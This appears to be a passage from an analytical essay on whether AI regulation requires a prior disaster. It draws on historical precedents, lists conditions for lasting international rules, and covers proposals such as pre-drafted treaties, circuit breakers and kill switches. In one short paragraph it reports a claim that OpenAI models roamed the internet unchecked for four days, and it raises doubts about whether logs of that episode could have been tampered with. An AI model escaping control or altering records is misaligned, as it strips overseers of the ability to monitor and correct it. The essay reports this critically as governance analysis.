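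Biologists also acted before an accident. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions, and the National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in June 1976. The scientific community was small enough to enforce a pause on itself, and most of its members depended on public grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many followed them. Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry but passed none. Officials began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than feared and a biotechnology industry grew.

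Optimists also often cite the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Antarctic Treaty banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and let members inspect one another's stations. It set aside competing territorial claims without requiring anyone to abandon them. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate, and both superpowers could still use the spy satellites they valued.

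| Rules | Shock beforehand | What they mainly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Nuclear tests, except underground |
| Suppliers' guidelines, 1978 | India's nuclear test | Exports that could help make a bomb |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | Military use of a continent with little military value |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None directly, though it followed Sputnik and the Cuban crisis | Orbiting nuclear weapons, which missiles outclassed |
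| Genetic engineering guidelines, 1976 | No accident | Some experiments, mostly for a few years |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Blinding lasers about to go on sale | A weapon of limited use |

In the four cases without a disaster, nobody gave up a large source of profit or a decisive military advantage. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is stronger evidence that governance doesn't require a disaster, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences that were expensive and militarily important without an accident forcing them to. Each had reason to think that defences would only make the other build more missiles, and the available systems did not work well. States can therefore restrain an important technology without a disaster if both sides think an arms race would leave them worse off.

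The EU's AI Act is a partial example of governing a technology without a disaster first. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Legislators added most of its rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the shock of its release still played a part. Europe also has few of the companies that build frontier models, so it had less to lose from regulating them than the United States or China.

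### Leaders who fear for their own lives

In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), Krueger argues that comparisons with disasters like Chernobyl mislead people. Politicians could wait for a Chernobyl before acting because a reactor accident was unlikely to kill them. A single AI incident could kill everyone, and a smaller one might not come first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they would treat a possible war with a rival power. Krueger thinks the public and its leaders mostly haven't paid attention or have heard misleading accounts, and that campaigners can correct both problems without anyone dying. Job losses or a harmless incident might also help. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise recommend that people react to the warnings they already have.

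In another essay, *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger predicts that people would move quickly from doing very little to wanting advanced AI chips gone. Many people would find a complete stop easier to understand and trust than a technical system of rules, and many dislike the idea of machines, even safe ones, making humans irrelevant.

Several readers disagreed. One replied to *Warning Shots* that most people change their minds when something visceral happens, even something fictional such as a film or a detailed scenario, and seldom because of an abstract prediction. A reader of the other essay compared stopping AI to stopping the Manhattan Project, with profit added to the military motive. Another suggested that leaders see a choice between gambling on AI, which might keep them in power, and losing power to China or to populists at home. One commenter who had just visited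 congressional offices was more hopeful, saying that most politicians don't want to risk extinction either but are afraid to speak out until they know voters will support them.

Krueger offers nuclear weapons as the best comparison, because governments understood their power before seeing an explosion and both superpowers later said they wanted disarmament. But the same history is also the best evidence against the theory, because American and Soviet leaders knew a nuclear war could kill them and still built tens of thousands of warheads. Each side thought having fewer than the other was more dangerous. As in Tan's model of the AI race, fear of a shared catastrophe was not enough to stop them.

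Krueger shows that a disaster isn't strictly necessary. In 2026 the American government became more cautious after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, which had harmed nobody. But *Warning Shots* doesn't explain the two difficult steps of convincing leaders that the danger to them is real and then giving them a way to trust their rivals.

### The conditions for lasting rules

The effect of a shock will depend a great deal on what is already in place. According to the Chatham House paper, a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers equally, it falls in a field where people already respect technical experts, and organisations exist to coordinate a response. In the paper's view, the 2008 financial crisis had these features and COVID-19 did not. The paper adds that reforms last only if the main participants' incentives are sufficiently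 aligned.

A similar list in a newsletter on AI and geopolitics is based on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. Its five conditions for an international agreement are existing institutions, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, political alignment and an available solution.

| Condition | Who lists it | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Both | Partly met. OpenAI identified its models after the Hugging Face attack, but people dispute AI's role at Minab |
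| Shared harm | Both, though Chatham House wants equal harm to all major powers | Barely met. Incidents have crossed borders, but none has hurt the United States and China alike |
| Institutions ready to coordinate | Both | Mostly unmet. No international body has the IAEA's standing |
| Respected experts | Chatham House | Partly met, best in cybersecurity |
| Aligned interests | Both | Unmet between the United States and China |
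| Solution available | The newsletter | Partly met. National bills exist, but no treaty text that the main powers accept |

AI does not fully meet any of these conditions, and even the clearest one is in doubt. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Ted Lieu, says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Krueger has asked whether OpenAI's own logs are enough to establish what the models did in that time, and whether anything could have tampered with those logs.

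These lists are only rough guides. Chatham House derived its conditions mainly from three detailed cases and the newsletter used four, so many other lists would fit the same history. Some conditions may also be results of a good response, as DuPont's substitutes for CFCs partly were. And Chernobyl led to treaties even though it did not hurt the major powers equally.

The lists are more useful for comparing possible AI disasters. Wilkinson and colleagues think a financial or infrastructure failure that hit every major power would be the most likely to lead to comprehensive rules. A narrow technical failure, like the WannaCry attack on hospitals, could lead to quick reform within a country because experts can handle it without top-level political negotiations. An attack by one country on another would be much less promising under either list, because the victim would have someone to blame.

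### What governments could prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to start building the missing conditions now. They mainly propose "off-the-shelf" treaties, which negotiators would draft before a crisis and governments would adopt during one. They cite as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a family of refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft existed years before enough governments agreed to it.

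A draft of this kind would need a fixed core of main obligations, separate modules that governments could choose to match the crisis, and existing organisations to enforce it. The modules might help to avoid a poor fit between law and crisis, as happened with Kefauver's drug bill. Countries would agree in advance on "red lines", such as using AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger set procedures.

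The other preparations are more practical:

- Government AI safety institutes, which already test models under agreements with companies, would get a formal role in emergencies and teams that could work across borders.
- Governments would write emergency powers in advance, with defined triggers and limits that courts could enforce.
- Companies would build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and switches that shut it down completely.
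- Rival governments would set up private channels modelled on the Moscow–Washington hotline, and allies would investigate incidents together so that they could name a cause jointly.
- Officials would rehearse crises, including how to explain them to the public without causing panic.

Middle-sized countries could host talks and use their control over parts of the supply chain. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries left out of the negotiations after 2008 had to accept rules that others wrote.

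Several of these steps need no treaty, and some would be useful even without a crisis. In the example at the start of this section, raising the chance of success after a shock from 40 to 50 per cent would add 6 percentage points to the overall chance of control, while a 10-point increase in the chance of success without a shock would add 4. Institutes that can test models and companies that report failures promptly should help with or without a shock.

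The treaty proposal has a problem that better drafting can't fix. Wilkinson and colleagues say that countries must agree on the core obligations at the first draft, but their argument is that the United States and China won't agree to binding rules at present. They would leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. The Baruch Plan failed over those questions, even after Hiroshima. A draft would save time on the wording, but negotiators would still face the hardest bargaining during the emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" to reaching agreement before a crisis.

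### Hoping for a disaster

People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, as fire brigades do. Elmore objects to people in AI safety who go further and say they have to hope for warning shots. She calls this callous and thinks it distracts them from trying to prevent the harm. Persuading people beforehand takes the same work whether or not a disaster comes.

Three philosophers had argued that preventing small AI accidents might make a catastrophe more likely, because people who never see an accident won't support a ban. So it might be better to deliberately let some accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly raise the risk of serious harm for a ban that might never pass and might prove unnecessary. It would also be hard to campaign convincingly on an accident one had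 made no effort to prevent.

The plan is a poor trade-off even without counting the people the disaster would hurt. With the same illustrative numbers, raising the chance of a shock from 60 to 70 per cent would raise the chance of control only from 28 to 31 per cent.

Sterri and Skjelbred prefer to build a movement around job losses, which companies would find harder to dismiss as a technical fault. They expect mass automation to come before AI can threaten human survival, because investors need to see profits before funding stronger models. But their plan has a similar moral problem. Gradual job losses might not unite people, so they suggest that campaigners may have to oppose policies that reduce the harm to workers: "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They consider this less objectionable than allowing accidents, since society already lets firms replace workers with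 machines and most people gain from it in the long run. They admit that rapid unemployment could also bring authoritarians to power, and that the strategy might defeat itself if the public found out.
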